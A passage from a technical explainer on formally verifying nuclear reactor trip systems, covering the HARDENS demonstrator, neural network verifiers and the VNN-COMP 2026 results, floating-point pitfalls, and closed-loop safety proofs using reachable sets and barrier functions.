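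In 2021 the NRC hired Galois, an American formal methods company, to build a demonstration reactor trip system in a project called HARDENS (High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety). Galois' *How Do You Modernize Safety Critical Designs in Nuclear Power?* reports that the work took nine months and was mostly finished by June 2022.

Carrying the proof from the design to the code depends on refinement. A detailed description refines a more abstract one if it allows only behaviour that the abstract one also allows. For example, a design that always trips in the cycle after a valid vote refines a requirement to trip within three cycles of the vote. A program that behaves like the design refines both, so it also trips within three cycles.

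The public repository, Galois' *HARDENS*, describes a series of increasingly detailed descriptions:

1. a specification in precise English, based on the NRC's request for proposals and engineering standards
2. a model of the system's parts and actions in SysML, a standard modelling language
3. formal requirements, written with a tool called FRET
4. an executable model of the whole system in a language called Cryptol, including its sensors and actuators
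5. C code and hardware designs

The evidence for the parts of the system varies in strength.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Formal requirements | Proof that they are consistent and complete, and that some system could satisfy them |
| Cryptol model | Checks and proofs that it meets the formal requirements |
| Critical software components | Proof that the code matches the model |
| Processor core | Proof that it follows the specification of its instruction set |
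| Chip containing the processor | Tests generated from the Cryptol model |
| Whole system | End-to-end tests on simulations, with tests on the full hardware still to come |

Some critical components have two versions, one that a tool generated from the model and one that a programmer wrote. Galois proved that both versions agree with the model and with each other. The system uses the two versions for redundancy, although any mistake in the model would affect both.

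Joe Kiniry, who led the project, says in Galois' article that it went "all the way down to formally verified binaries and hardware". The repository supports a narrower claim. Galois generated code for only a few critical components, and the assurance for the binaries (the finished machine code) comes from the optional use of CompCert and therefore depends on CompCert's trusted computing base. The repository also describes the links between some of the descriptions as "semi-formal", so not all of the links are proofs.

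At the end of the first phase, Galois had a verified processor core running on a circuit board but had only sketched the three-core chip that was to contain it. Galois' project page, written after the final delivery to the NRC, lists the three-core chip as part of the system. The project did not cover security engineering, although a proof about the original program would no longer apply if an attacker changed the program.

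### What the safety case exposed

A separate team then tried to organise the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team wrote down each claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind it, then looked for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument (Bloomfield, 2024, *Assuring Transformative Technologies*).

Some of the gaps were in the records. The repository often contained instructions for generating evidence instead of the evidence itself, and the team assumed that the instructions would work. The team could not find some other evidence, and it had trouble tracing the formal requirements back to the NRC's original request. If a requirement gets lost at that stage, every later proof can succeed without checking it.

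It was also unclear in some places whether one description of the design had been proved to refine another or merely restated it in a different notation. The handwritten code for the operator's display and the system's self-tests lacked adequate requirements and specifications. The team raised doubts about how the design handled the required independence between parts of the system.

Birla and colleagues say that the gaps were "mostly in secondary or supporting evidence". This is a fair description of files that someone could regenerate. It is less convincing for channel independence, because the proofs that a protection system survives a single failure assume that a failure in one channel does not spread to the others. But Bloomfield cautions that some of the doubts may come from the team's own misunderstandings and others from the demonstration's limited scope. The exercise did not try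 to decide whether HARDENS would be acceptable in a real plant.

HARDENS remains a demonstrator, and its repository describes the material as "not a finalized product". No regulator has licensed it. Galois says it delivered the system for a tiny fraction of the usual cost, but the comparison is weak because commercial suppliers' costs also include equipment qualification and licensing. A follow-on project, SAFEFRAME, is adding safety requirements and studying how a regulator could review this kind of design.

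According to the abstract of Bloomfield's talk, the NRC's longer-term question is whether such methods can provide enough assurance without diverse redundancy. HARDENS doesn't answer that question, and the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* page still listed the project as research in May 2026. But in September 2025 the agency published criteria for evaluating safety cases for the digital systems that protect operating reactors, so applicants now have some idea of what a reviewer would look for.

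### The assumptions behind an end-to-end claim

Two NRC staff members, Birla and Carte (2025), in *From abstract performance-based regulatory requirements to verifiable engineering requirements*, argue that the search for hazards has to extend to everything the trip function depends on, including data, tools and the people who do the engineering. They add that failing to find any more uncontrolled hazards doesn't mean that none exist. A claim that proved software will shut down a real reactor whenever necessary rests on at least these assumptions:

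- The requirements include every condition that calls for a trip, and the limits are strict enough to protect the fuel.
- The model of the plant allows everything that the real plant can do. If an analyst excludes sudden jumps in pressure to avoid far-fetched counterexamples, the proof doesn't cover a real jump.
- Enough sensors give accurate readings in time, with no calibration error shared by all the channels.
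- The processors, memory, networks and trip breakers behave as their models specify, apart from the failures that the proof includes.
- The tools and other components in the trusted computing base are correct, and the separate proofs give the same meaning to the descriptions they share.
- The plant runs the version that the engineers verified, with the same settings, and anyone who changes it repeats the affected proofs. Birla and Carte warn that records of changes around a protection system may not be detailed enough, and that engineers may not adequately understand the cumulative effect of those changes.

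## Proving limits on what a trained neural network can output

A huge number of possible inputs does not by itself rule out a proof about a neural network, though people often say it does. A network with five inputs, each a 32-bit number, can receive up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many to enumerate. Reactor logic also has too many states to enumerate, but NuSMV needed only about a second per property for VTT's model with 8.85 × 10⁴⁵ states, because symbolic model checking handles large sets of states together. The feasibility of a proof depends on whether the system's structure lets one calculation cover many cases.

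Many networks do have such a structure. Their neurons, like the two in the invented trip network, output max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of their inputs. Engineers call this function ReLU. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula such as 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1, because the remaining steps only multiply by fixed numbers and add. If each input can vary within a fixed range, a linear formula reaches its largest and smallest values where every input is at one end of its range, so one short calculation covers infinitely many inputs.

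The verifiers at Darlington could also check the software one block at a time, because each block had its own requirement. Nobody writes a requirement for a single neuron, so a proof about a neural network usually has to cover the whole network.

### Bounding two neurons

A small network with one input shows how the calculation works:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5), for *x* from 0 to 1

Suppose we want to know the range of *y*. The simplest method passes a range through each step:

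1. *x* is between 0 and 1, so ReLU(*x*) is between 0 and 1.
2. *x* − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. *y* is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

These interval bounds are correct but loose. For *y* to reach −0.5, ReLU(*x*) would have to be 0, which requires *x* = 0, and ReLU(*x* − 0.5) would have to be 0.5, which requires *x* = 1. The method treats the two neurons as if they could have different inputs.

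We can recover the true range by splitting at *x* = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on.

| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 0.5) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | *x* | 0 | *x*, so between 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | *x* | *x* − 0.5 | *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5 |

So *y* is always between 0 and 0.5. The split works here because we also kept the formulas. With intervals alone, the upper half would still give a range of 0 to 1. Cutting that half into 50 pieces would narrow the range to between 0.49 and 0.51, but no number of pieces would make it exact.

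### Linear bounds

A network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated region. One of the strongest is α,β-CROWN, which some of its developers describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It carries two linear formulas through the network instead of a range of numbers. One formula is never above the true value, and the other is never below it.

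A neuron that stays on or off throughout the region needs no approximation. If its sum *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the neuron is undecided, and two straight lines enclose it:

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), where α is any number from 0 to 1

For the second neuron in the example, *l* is −0.5 and *u* is 0.5, so its output is at most 0.5*x*. This gives *y* ≥ *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x*, which is never negative. With α = 1, the neuron's output is at least *x* − 0.5, so *y* is at most 0.5. The limits of 0 and 0.5 are exact, and we found them without any splitting. With α = 0, we would learn only that *y* ≤ *x*, which allows values up to 1.

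The verifier automatically searches for values of α that give tight bounds. Every value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can make the result looser but not wrong.

The invented trip network had a temperature *t*, a power *p* and the score *s* = ReLU(*t* + *p* − 1) + 0.5 × ReLU(*t* − *p*). Its score had to be at least 0.40 whenever *t* was 0.9 or more. Interval bounds show only that the score is at least 0. If we use α = 1 for the second neuron and leave α free for the first, the linear bound is

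*s* ≥ α(*t* + *p* − 1) + 0.5(*t* − *p*)

For *t* from 0.9 to 1 and *p* from 0 to 1, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −0.05 with α = 0 and 0.35 with α = 1. With α = 0.5, the power *p* cancels out, leaving *s* ≥ *t* − 0.5, which is at least 0.40. Searching over α alone therefore finds the proof that previously took some algebra.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a property that holds. Suppose the same network's score must also never exceed 1.02. Both neurons' sums can range from −0.1 to 1, and the upper lines give a limit of about 1.045. The score's true maximum is 1, so it meets the requirement, but the bound is too high to show this.

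The verifier can then check two cases. If the second neuron is on, its output is exactly *t* − *p*. If it is off, its output is 0. The bound falls to 1 in both cases, and there are no others, so the property is proved.

The general method, called branch and bound, repeats this as often as necessary:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole region. If they satisfy the property, this region is finished.
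2. If they don't, run the network on promising inputs in the region. A counterexample ends the search.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat the process for each part.

A split can halve the range of one input or separate the cases in which one neuron is on and off. The French tool PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, according to Li and colleagues. If a verifier runs out of time before it can decide, it returns "unknown", which doesn't count for or against the network.

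Splitting makes a big difference even for small networks. SuperSimple, an entry in the competition, uses linear bounds with optimised slopes but never splits. On a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 139.

### When the cases multiply

Each undecided neuron can be on or off, so *k* undecided neurons have 2*ᵏ* combinations. Twenty have about a million, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier that had to check every combination would be practical only for the smallest networks.

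A verifier usually doesn't have to check every combination of neurons being on or off. Within a small region of inputs, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout, and bounds on the output often settle whether the limit holds there while many other neurons are still undecided. Some combinations are also impossible. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and ten lines can divide a square into at most 56 pieces, far fewer than the 1,024 combinations of ten neurons. Later layers can create more pieces, but a network with few inputs still tends to be easier to check. This is encouraging for reactor protection, where each trip depends on a handful of measurements.

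There is a theoretical limit, however. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed that a network can represent any 3-SAT problem, a standard hard puzzle. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a version of the construction:

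- True is 1 and false is 0. One neuron per clause detects whether the clause fails. For the clause above, it computes ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which is 1 when *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 0 for every other choice.
- The network subtracts the sum of these neurons from 1. The output is 1 exactly when no clause fails.
- Further neurons compute *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each variable *x*. Between 0 and 1 this is zero only at the two ends, so requiring it to be zero excludes values such as 0.5. (The condition in the original proof let such values through, and this one repairs it.)

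A verifier that could quickly decide whether a property holds for any given ReLU network could also quickly solve any 3-SAT problem, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

This result concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network may still be easy to check. The problem is also still solvable, because trying all the on/off combinations would eventually give an answer. Nor is the difficulty unique to networks. The SAT solvers that VTT uses for bounded model checking of reactor logic also solve an NP-complete problem, and they found faults in real designs within seconds.

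The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all of them within the limit of about 100 seconds per network. Harder formulas surely exist, but the NP-completeness of the general problem is a poor reason to give up on verifying a particular network.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, has run every year since 2020 and had 13 tools in 2026. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related problems. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gains none for giving no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

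The main part of the competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 (94%) of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. PyRAT came third with 2,679. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. The 2025 results come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

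| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Artificial "two-level lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Planning power flow in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Images, with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
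| Images, with a short time limit (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Images in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Larger images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify, just as the number of states did not for reactor logic. Networks with up to 67 million parameters were easy when they had only two inputs, although many of those parameters are zero. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller but use more complicated functions than ReLU, and well over a third of their problems remained unsolved. VGGNet-16 had only 18 problems, some of which changed a single pixel.

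The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude images that a basic method could already verify, so their percentages are success rates on harder-than-average images. Many benchmarks draw new problems each year, so a change of one or two points means little. The rise on CIFAR-100 is large enough that it probably reflects real progress. The result for power-flow planning also rose, by about seven points, but the other results in the table barely changed.

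Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster over the years. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. When researchers first checked these networks' properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds. Of the 186 properties, 47 were false.

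The competition's entrants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main part, and α,β-CROWN's team proposed at least seven of the 24. Teams can also tune their tools for known benchmarks. A utility that uses these tools on a new network might therefore get somewhat worse results.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main part. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples. For a reactor, a false proof is much worse, because an engineer can expose an invalid counterexample by running the network on it.

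False proofs are also harder for the organisers to detect, because somebody has to find a valid counterexample first. The tool ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer properties were true, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT's result could be right but looks doubtful. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems that had counterexamples, so false proofs on it would probably go unnoticed.

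Another benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was there.

Anyone who relies on a verifier's proof therefore adds the verifier to the trusted computing base. Ladner and colleagues mention a long-term goal of requiring tools to output proofs that can be checked separately, which would reduce that trust to a smaller checking program. Until then, an engineer can run several verifiers, which have become easier to build. Two researchers used the AI system Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which placed second and gave no wrong answers. But agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence when they use the same methods, and Vibecheck uses some of α,β-CROWN's.

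### Rounding can break a proof

The bounds on the two small networks are based on exact arithmetic. Computers usually store a network's numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which has about seven significant digits, and round the result of every operation.

Rounding is enough to break the proof about the invented trip network. According to the proof, the network's score can never fall below 0.40, the level at which the reactor trips, when *t* is at least 0.9. But 32-bit numbers can't represent 0.9 and 0.1 exactly. If a computer uses the nearest ones for *t* and *p*, the network's score is 0.39999998, and the reactor doesn't trip.

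Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes to 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last binary digit of 16,777,217. So 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to attack verifiers. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently depending on which is used. A neuron that calculated the sum above could do this, because later neurons could respond differently to 0 and 1. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They conclude that bounds on the exact output do not guarantee anything about the deployed network's output, and that guarantees which do are much harder to compute.

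These networks were deliberately malicious, so the result doesn't show how often rounding matters in ordinary ones. A little evidence on this comes from Manino and colleagues, who translated competition networks into ordinary C programs and looked at 208 properties for which verifiers had found counterexamples. For 206 of them, at least one counterexample still worked in the C program. This suggests that rounding rarely changes the answer, though the test covered only counterexamples, not proofs.

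SoftSign, an alternative to ReLU, is the function *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which in exact arithmetic never falls as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding can make it fall slightly. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that a hotter reading never lowers a network's score could fail in the same way.

### How the competition changed its rules

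The organisers had the same problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. The number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495 when counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth were accepted. Most came from SobolBox, which tests sampled inputs and can report that a property holds without proving it.

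Without the tolerance, the results contradicted each other. On one benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 50 counterexamples and another tool, CORA, received credit for 18 proofs, so the official results listed at least 18 properties as both true and false.

In 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the stated region. They then ran the network on that input with one fixed version of the software and checked the output:

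- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against anyone else's proof.

This rule is sensible for a competition because it doesn't penalize tools for tiny differences in arithmetic. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. For a reactor, the result from the plant's own computer is the one that matters.

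### Checking the program that actually runs

A more direct approach is to treat the network as a program and verify its code, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested how well general-purpose software verifiers can do this. They wrote 912 C programs, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a property they expected to be true or false. They then ran eight established verifiers on each program, allowing 15 minutes of processor time per run.

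On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made little difference. The tools have improved since 2018, partly because an earlier version of this benchmark exposed their weaknesses, but they are far from ready to verify the networks that VNN-COMP verifiers handle easily.

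The study also shows that enumeration sometimes works. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all. Manino and colleagues did this for functions with one input. For small networks that approximate a curve, they tried every value in the range of interest. This method checks the real program, including all its rounding. With two inputs, it would need up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ runs.

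For small networks, leaving a margin for rounding error is probably the practical solution. Lowering the trip threshold in the invented network from 0.40 to 0.399 would leave a margin more than 10,000 times the rounding error. To justify such a margin, an engineer can fix the order of operations and widen the bounds after each operation by the largest possible rounding error. This would also expose the malicious sum, because its possible rounding error is as large as 1. In large networks, the accumulated errors may make the bounds too loose to be useful.

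### Which sizes and properties are within reach

The ACAS Xu results show that engineers can now routinely prove limits on the outputs of a network with a few hundred ReLU neurons and a handful of inputs, provided that the limits are true and leave some room for rounding. Each proof applies only to a network with fixed parameters. Engineers would have to repeat it after retraining, much as the Darlington team reran its proofs when a document changed.

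Proofs are often possible for networks with millions of parameters, but they usually cover only tiny regions of input, such as all small changes to one photograph. Manino and colleagues put the practical limit at a few million neurons, far below the size of today's large language models. The competition's sentence benchmark avoids this problem by verifying only a small classifier, which receives 30 numbers that a language model has calculated from each sentence. The proof doesn't show that the language model calculated those numbers sensibly.

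Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often makes them less accurate. One benchmark used networks that sort small images into ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2 out of 255, the best network classified 84% of unchanged images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would stay correct. When the values could change by up to 8, the corresponding network classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% would stay correct. Even for networks trained in this way, 5% of the searches reached the 1,000-second time limit.

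A trained network may lack a useful property. A benchmark introduced in 2026 had 50 properties requiring ACAS Xu networks to be monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Several tools found counterexamples to all 50. A designer who needs such a property probably has to build it into the network or its training.

Other properties cannot be proved because nobody can state them precisely. A verifier can prove that a network gives the same answer for every small change to a picture of a stop sign, but not that it recognises stop signs, because no formula defines which pictures contain one. Properties are easier to state for networks whose inputs are a few physical quantities, since engineers can at least write limits in terms of temperature, pressure and power. A proved limit still covers only the network's output for a given reading, and the reactor's response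 to that output depends on the rest of the plant.

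## Linking a network's outputs to the safety of the reactor

A network verifier can prove that a network's output stays below a limit, but someone has to choose the limit. At Darlington, engineers wrote tables that gave the right result for every possible measurement, and the people verifying the program compared it with those tables. Developers often train a network because they have thousands of examples of good answers but no such table.

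This suggests an argument against trying to verify learned components at all. A proof compares a system with a requirement. If a learned component had a requirement, its developers would have programmed the component directly, so it has none and there is nothing to prove.

Engineers can write a useful requirement for a neural network without specifying the right output for every input. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, separates functional requirements, such as "the temperature should stabilize around 30°C", from safety requirements, such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C". Engineers can agree on the 60°C limit even if nobody knows the best fan speed for every combination of weather and load.

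How far the argument from a network's outputs to the reactor's safety holds depends on what the network does. If the network approximates a known calculation, the requirement is complete because the calculation defines the correct output for every input. There is almost no such requirement for a network that classifies patterns of sensor readings. A network that moves control rods has a clear requirement, but it specifies how the reactor must behave rather than what the network must output.

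### Approximating a known calculation

When an accurate calculation is too slow for the computer that will use the result, developers can run it many times in advance and train a network to imitate it. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* describes a network that estimates how far an aircraft will roll after landing, given its weight and speed, the wind, the slope of the runway and other conditions. A warning system then warns the pilots to go around if the runway is too short.

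The missing-requirement argument fails here, because the original calculation defines the right answer. If *f* is the calculation and *N* is the network, the property to prove is

|*N*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ ε for every input *x* in the region of interest

Suppose a reactor should trip when a calculated quantity reaches 100, and engineers have proved that the network's output is always within 2 of the calculated value. They can set the network's trip level to 98, so that it never misses a trip, because its output is at least 98 whenever the calculated value is 100 or more. However, the network may also trip the reactor when the calculated value is only 96.

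If *f* is a formula, a network verifier can often prove the bound directly. For example, α,β-CROWN accepts any function built from supported operations, including multiplication, exponentials and sines, so an engineer can give it *N* − *f*. This is unlikely to work if *f* is a reference program that has thousands of lines and solves equations by repeated approximation. In that case, the engineer can compare the network with the program only at sampled inputs. Testing every combination of 11 values for each of six inputs would require about 1.8 million runs, which would take more than three years at one minute per run. The engineer would also need to know how quickly *N* and *f* can change between samples. A verifier can bound this rate for the network, but someone has to derive the bound for the program from the physics.

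Loose bounds can also make a good network look unsafe. In Urban's example, a toy network with 12 hidden neurons should always advise landing on a runway of length 2,500 when its inputs lie in a certain range. Interval bounds allow an estimated braking distance of up to about 5,586, which is longer than the runway, so the analysis raises an alarm. The alarm is false because no input produces the combination of neuron values behind that figure.

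Proving the network's maximum error doesn't prove that the calculation is right. If the calculation can itself be 3 units too low, the trip level has to fall to 95 to allow for both errors. The proof also doesn't apply outside the region of interest, so something else has to detect when the plant leaves that region.

### Classifying sensor patterns

A network might learn from recorded readings to distinguish normal operation from a leaking pipe or a stuck valve. No formula defines which patterns of readings mean a leak, so engineers usually prove that the network's answers are stable. They take a recorded pattern *x*₀ and prove that the network gives the same answer for every pattern in which each reading differs from its value in *x*₀ by at most ε. According to Fink and colleagues, most verification algorithms and tools handle only small changes around a fixed input.

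Stability is useful because sensors are noisy, and tiny fluctuations in their readings shouldn't change a diagnosis. But stability has little to do with correctness, since a network that outputs "normal" for every input is perfectly stable and misses every fault.

The proof also does not cover inputs far from the recorded ones. Suppose there are 20 sensors with readings scaled from 0 to 1, and engineers have proved stability within 0.02 of 10,000 recorded patterns. Each proof covers a box 0.04 wide in each of 20 dimensions, which is about 10⁻²⁸ of all possible combinations of readings. Together, the 10,000 boxes cover at most about 10⁻²⁴.

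This comparison is a little unfair, since physics rules out most of the other combinations of readings. But an unrecorded accident may well produce readings unlike any in the data, and the diagnosis matters most then. Larger boxes wouldn't solve the problem, because the diagnosis has to change somewhere between a normal pattern and a leak.

Engineers can go beyond checking the network near recorded patterns by taking partial requirements from physics. For example, they might require that the network never outputs "normal" when coolant pressure is below a certain value. A verifier can try to prove this for every combination of the other readings. The network could still misclassify any pattern that no rule covers. If the rules gave the correct classification for every pattern, the plant could use them instead of the network. The argument that there is no full requirement to verify against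 is therefore strongest for classification.

### Moving control rods

It is easy to require that a reactor's power never exceed 110% of its full value, even though nobody has a table of the best rod movement for every reactor condition. Fink and colleagues describe the process that new machine learning standards recommend for deriving such a requirement. A safety engineer starts from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns the result into limits on the plant, and a specialist in formal methods translates those limits into a form that a tool can check. They often have to repeat the process because they use different terms. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet cover neural networks in safety systems.

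Proving properties of a network's individual outputs is not enough to prove that the plant stays within a limit. In earlier work at CERN, Lopez and colleagues checked a network that controls a cooling tower. One property was that at least one input makes the network choose a fan speed in a given range. They used a verifier to try to prove that no such input exists, so that any counterexample would be one. A counterexample shows that the network can choose a speed in that range, but not that the water stays cool enough.

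Whether the water stays cool depends on the closed loop, which is the controller and the plant considered together over time. Let *x*ₜ be the state of the plant at step *t*, such as its power, temperatures and rod positions. If *f* now stands for a model of the plant, the loop is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *N*(*x*ₜ))

and the property is that *x*ₜ is safe for every *t*. The network's output affects its own next input, so a small error can grow or shrink.

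### Following the loop step by step

The most direct method is to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can reach from given initial states. The verifier starts with a set *R*₀ of initial states and calculates a set *R*₁ that contains every state the loop can reach in one step, then a set *R*₂ for the second step, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for that many steps. The plant's state also changes between steps, so a thorough verification covers the states in between.

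The exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so verifiers enclose them in larger sets with simple shapes. The larger sets can't leave out a dangerous state, but any extra states go into the next calculation, which adds more.

An invented example shows how quickly this problem can grow. Let *d* be the difference between a reactor's power and its target, in percent of full power. A network with two neurons calculates *N*(*d*) = ReLU(*d*) − ReLU(−*d*), which equals *d*. Every second, the rods remove half of the difference, so the next value is *d* − 0.5 × *N*(*d*) = *d*/2. Suppose *d* starts between −4 and 4.

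| Step | True range of *d* | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to 4 | −4 to 4 |
| 1 | −2 to 2 | −6 to 6 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −9 to 9 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −13.5 to 13.5 |

Interval bounds treat *d* and *N*(*d*) as unrelated, so they include the impossible case where power is 4 too high but the network reacts as if it were 4 too low. As a result, the calculated range grows by 50% at every step, although the true range halves. If the limit is 10, this method wrongly reports a possible violation at step 3.

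Linear bounds on the whole step avoid this error and give exactly −2 to 2 after one step. Li and colleagues recommend this way of calculating reachable sets with α,β-CROWN.

A second source of error appears when the plant has several state variables and the verifier encloses each set of possible states in a box. Suppose the errors in power and temperature are always equal, and both can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The smallest box around these states also contains a power error of 1 with a temperature error of −1, which can't happen. If the next power error is the difference between the two, its true value is always 0, but the box allows anything from −2 to 2. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) reduce this overestimate in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* by solving several steps as one larger problem, without drawing boxes in between, though the larger problem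 takes longer to solve.

A step-by-step calculation can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time. In the example, the range after one step, −2 to 2, lies inside the starting range of −4 to 4, so every later range must also lie inside −4 to 4. A model checker can stop for the same reason when a round finds no new states. The step-by-step method works only if the calculated sets stop growing, and accumulated over-estimates often prevent that.

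### Barrier functions

A barrier function avoids calculating the states at every step. It assigns a number *h*(*x*) to every state of the plant, which works like a measure of the remaining safety margin. For a plant that changes continuously, d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *N*(*x*)), the function has to meet three conditions:

1. *h*(*x*) < 0 for every unsafe state *x*.
2. *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every starting state *x*.
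3. ∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *N*(*x*)) ≥ −α*h*(*x*) for every state *x* with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, where α is a positive constant.

The left-hand side of condition 3 is the rate at which *h* changes as the plant moves. The condition allows the margin to shrink, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it is at least *h*₀e^(−α*t*) after time *t*, so it never becomes negative and the plant never reaches an unsafe state.

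Take a very simple reactor in which *p* is the power as a fraction of full power, and the network directly sets its growth rate, so that d*p*/d*t* = *p* × *N*(*p*). Power must not exceed 1.1. We can use *h*(*p*) = 1.1 − *p*, which is negative exactly when the reactor is unsafe. It falls as fast as *p* rises, so with α = 1, condition 3 becomes

*p* × *N*(*p*) ≤ 1.1 − *p* for every *p* from 0 to 1.1

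| Power | Highest growth rate allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37.5% per second |
| 1.0 | 10% per second |
| 1.05 | 4.8% per second |
| 1.1 | 0 |

This condition limits the network's output for each input, which a network verifier can check. One such check replaces computing an endless series of reachable sets. If power starts at 1.0, the margin starts at 0.1 and is still at least 0.005 after three seconds, so power is then at most 1.095.

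Real rods take time to move, which makes a good barrier harder to find. Suppose the rods can lower the growth rate *r* by at most 0.01 per second, every second. If power is 1.0 and growing at 5% per second, the rods need five seconds to stop the growth. By then, power has reached e^0.125, or about 1.13. The reactor was within its limit at the start, but no action could have kept it there. The barrier therefore has to include the growth rate:

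*h*(*p*, *r*) = ln(1.1/*p*) − *r*²/0.02 when *r* is positive, and ln(1.1/*p*) otherwise

At full power, this is negative for any growth rate above about 4.4% per second. The example still leaves out most reactor physics, including the effect of temperature on the chain reaction.

For a complicated plant, people often train a second network to serve as the barrier *h*. A badly trained barrier should fail the check, which limits the risk of this approach. But a failed check doesn't show that the plant is unsafe, since another barrier might work.

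### Plants and networks within reach

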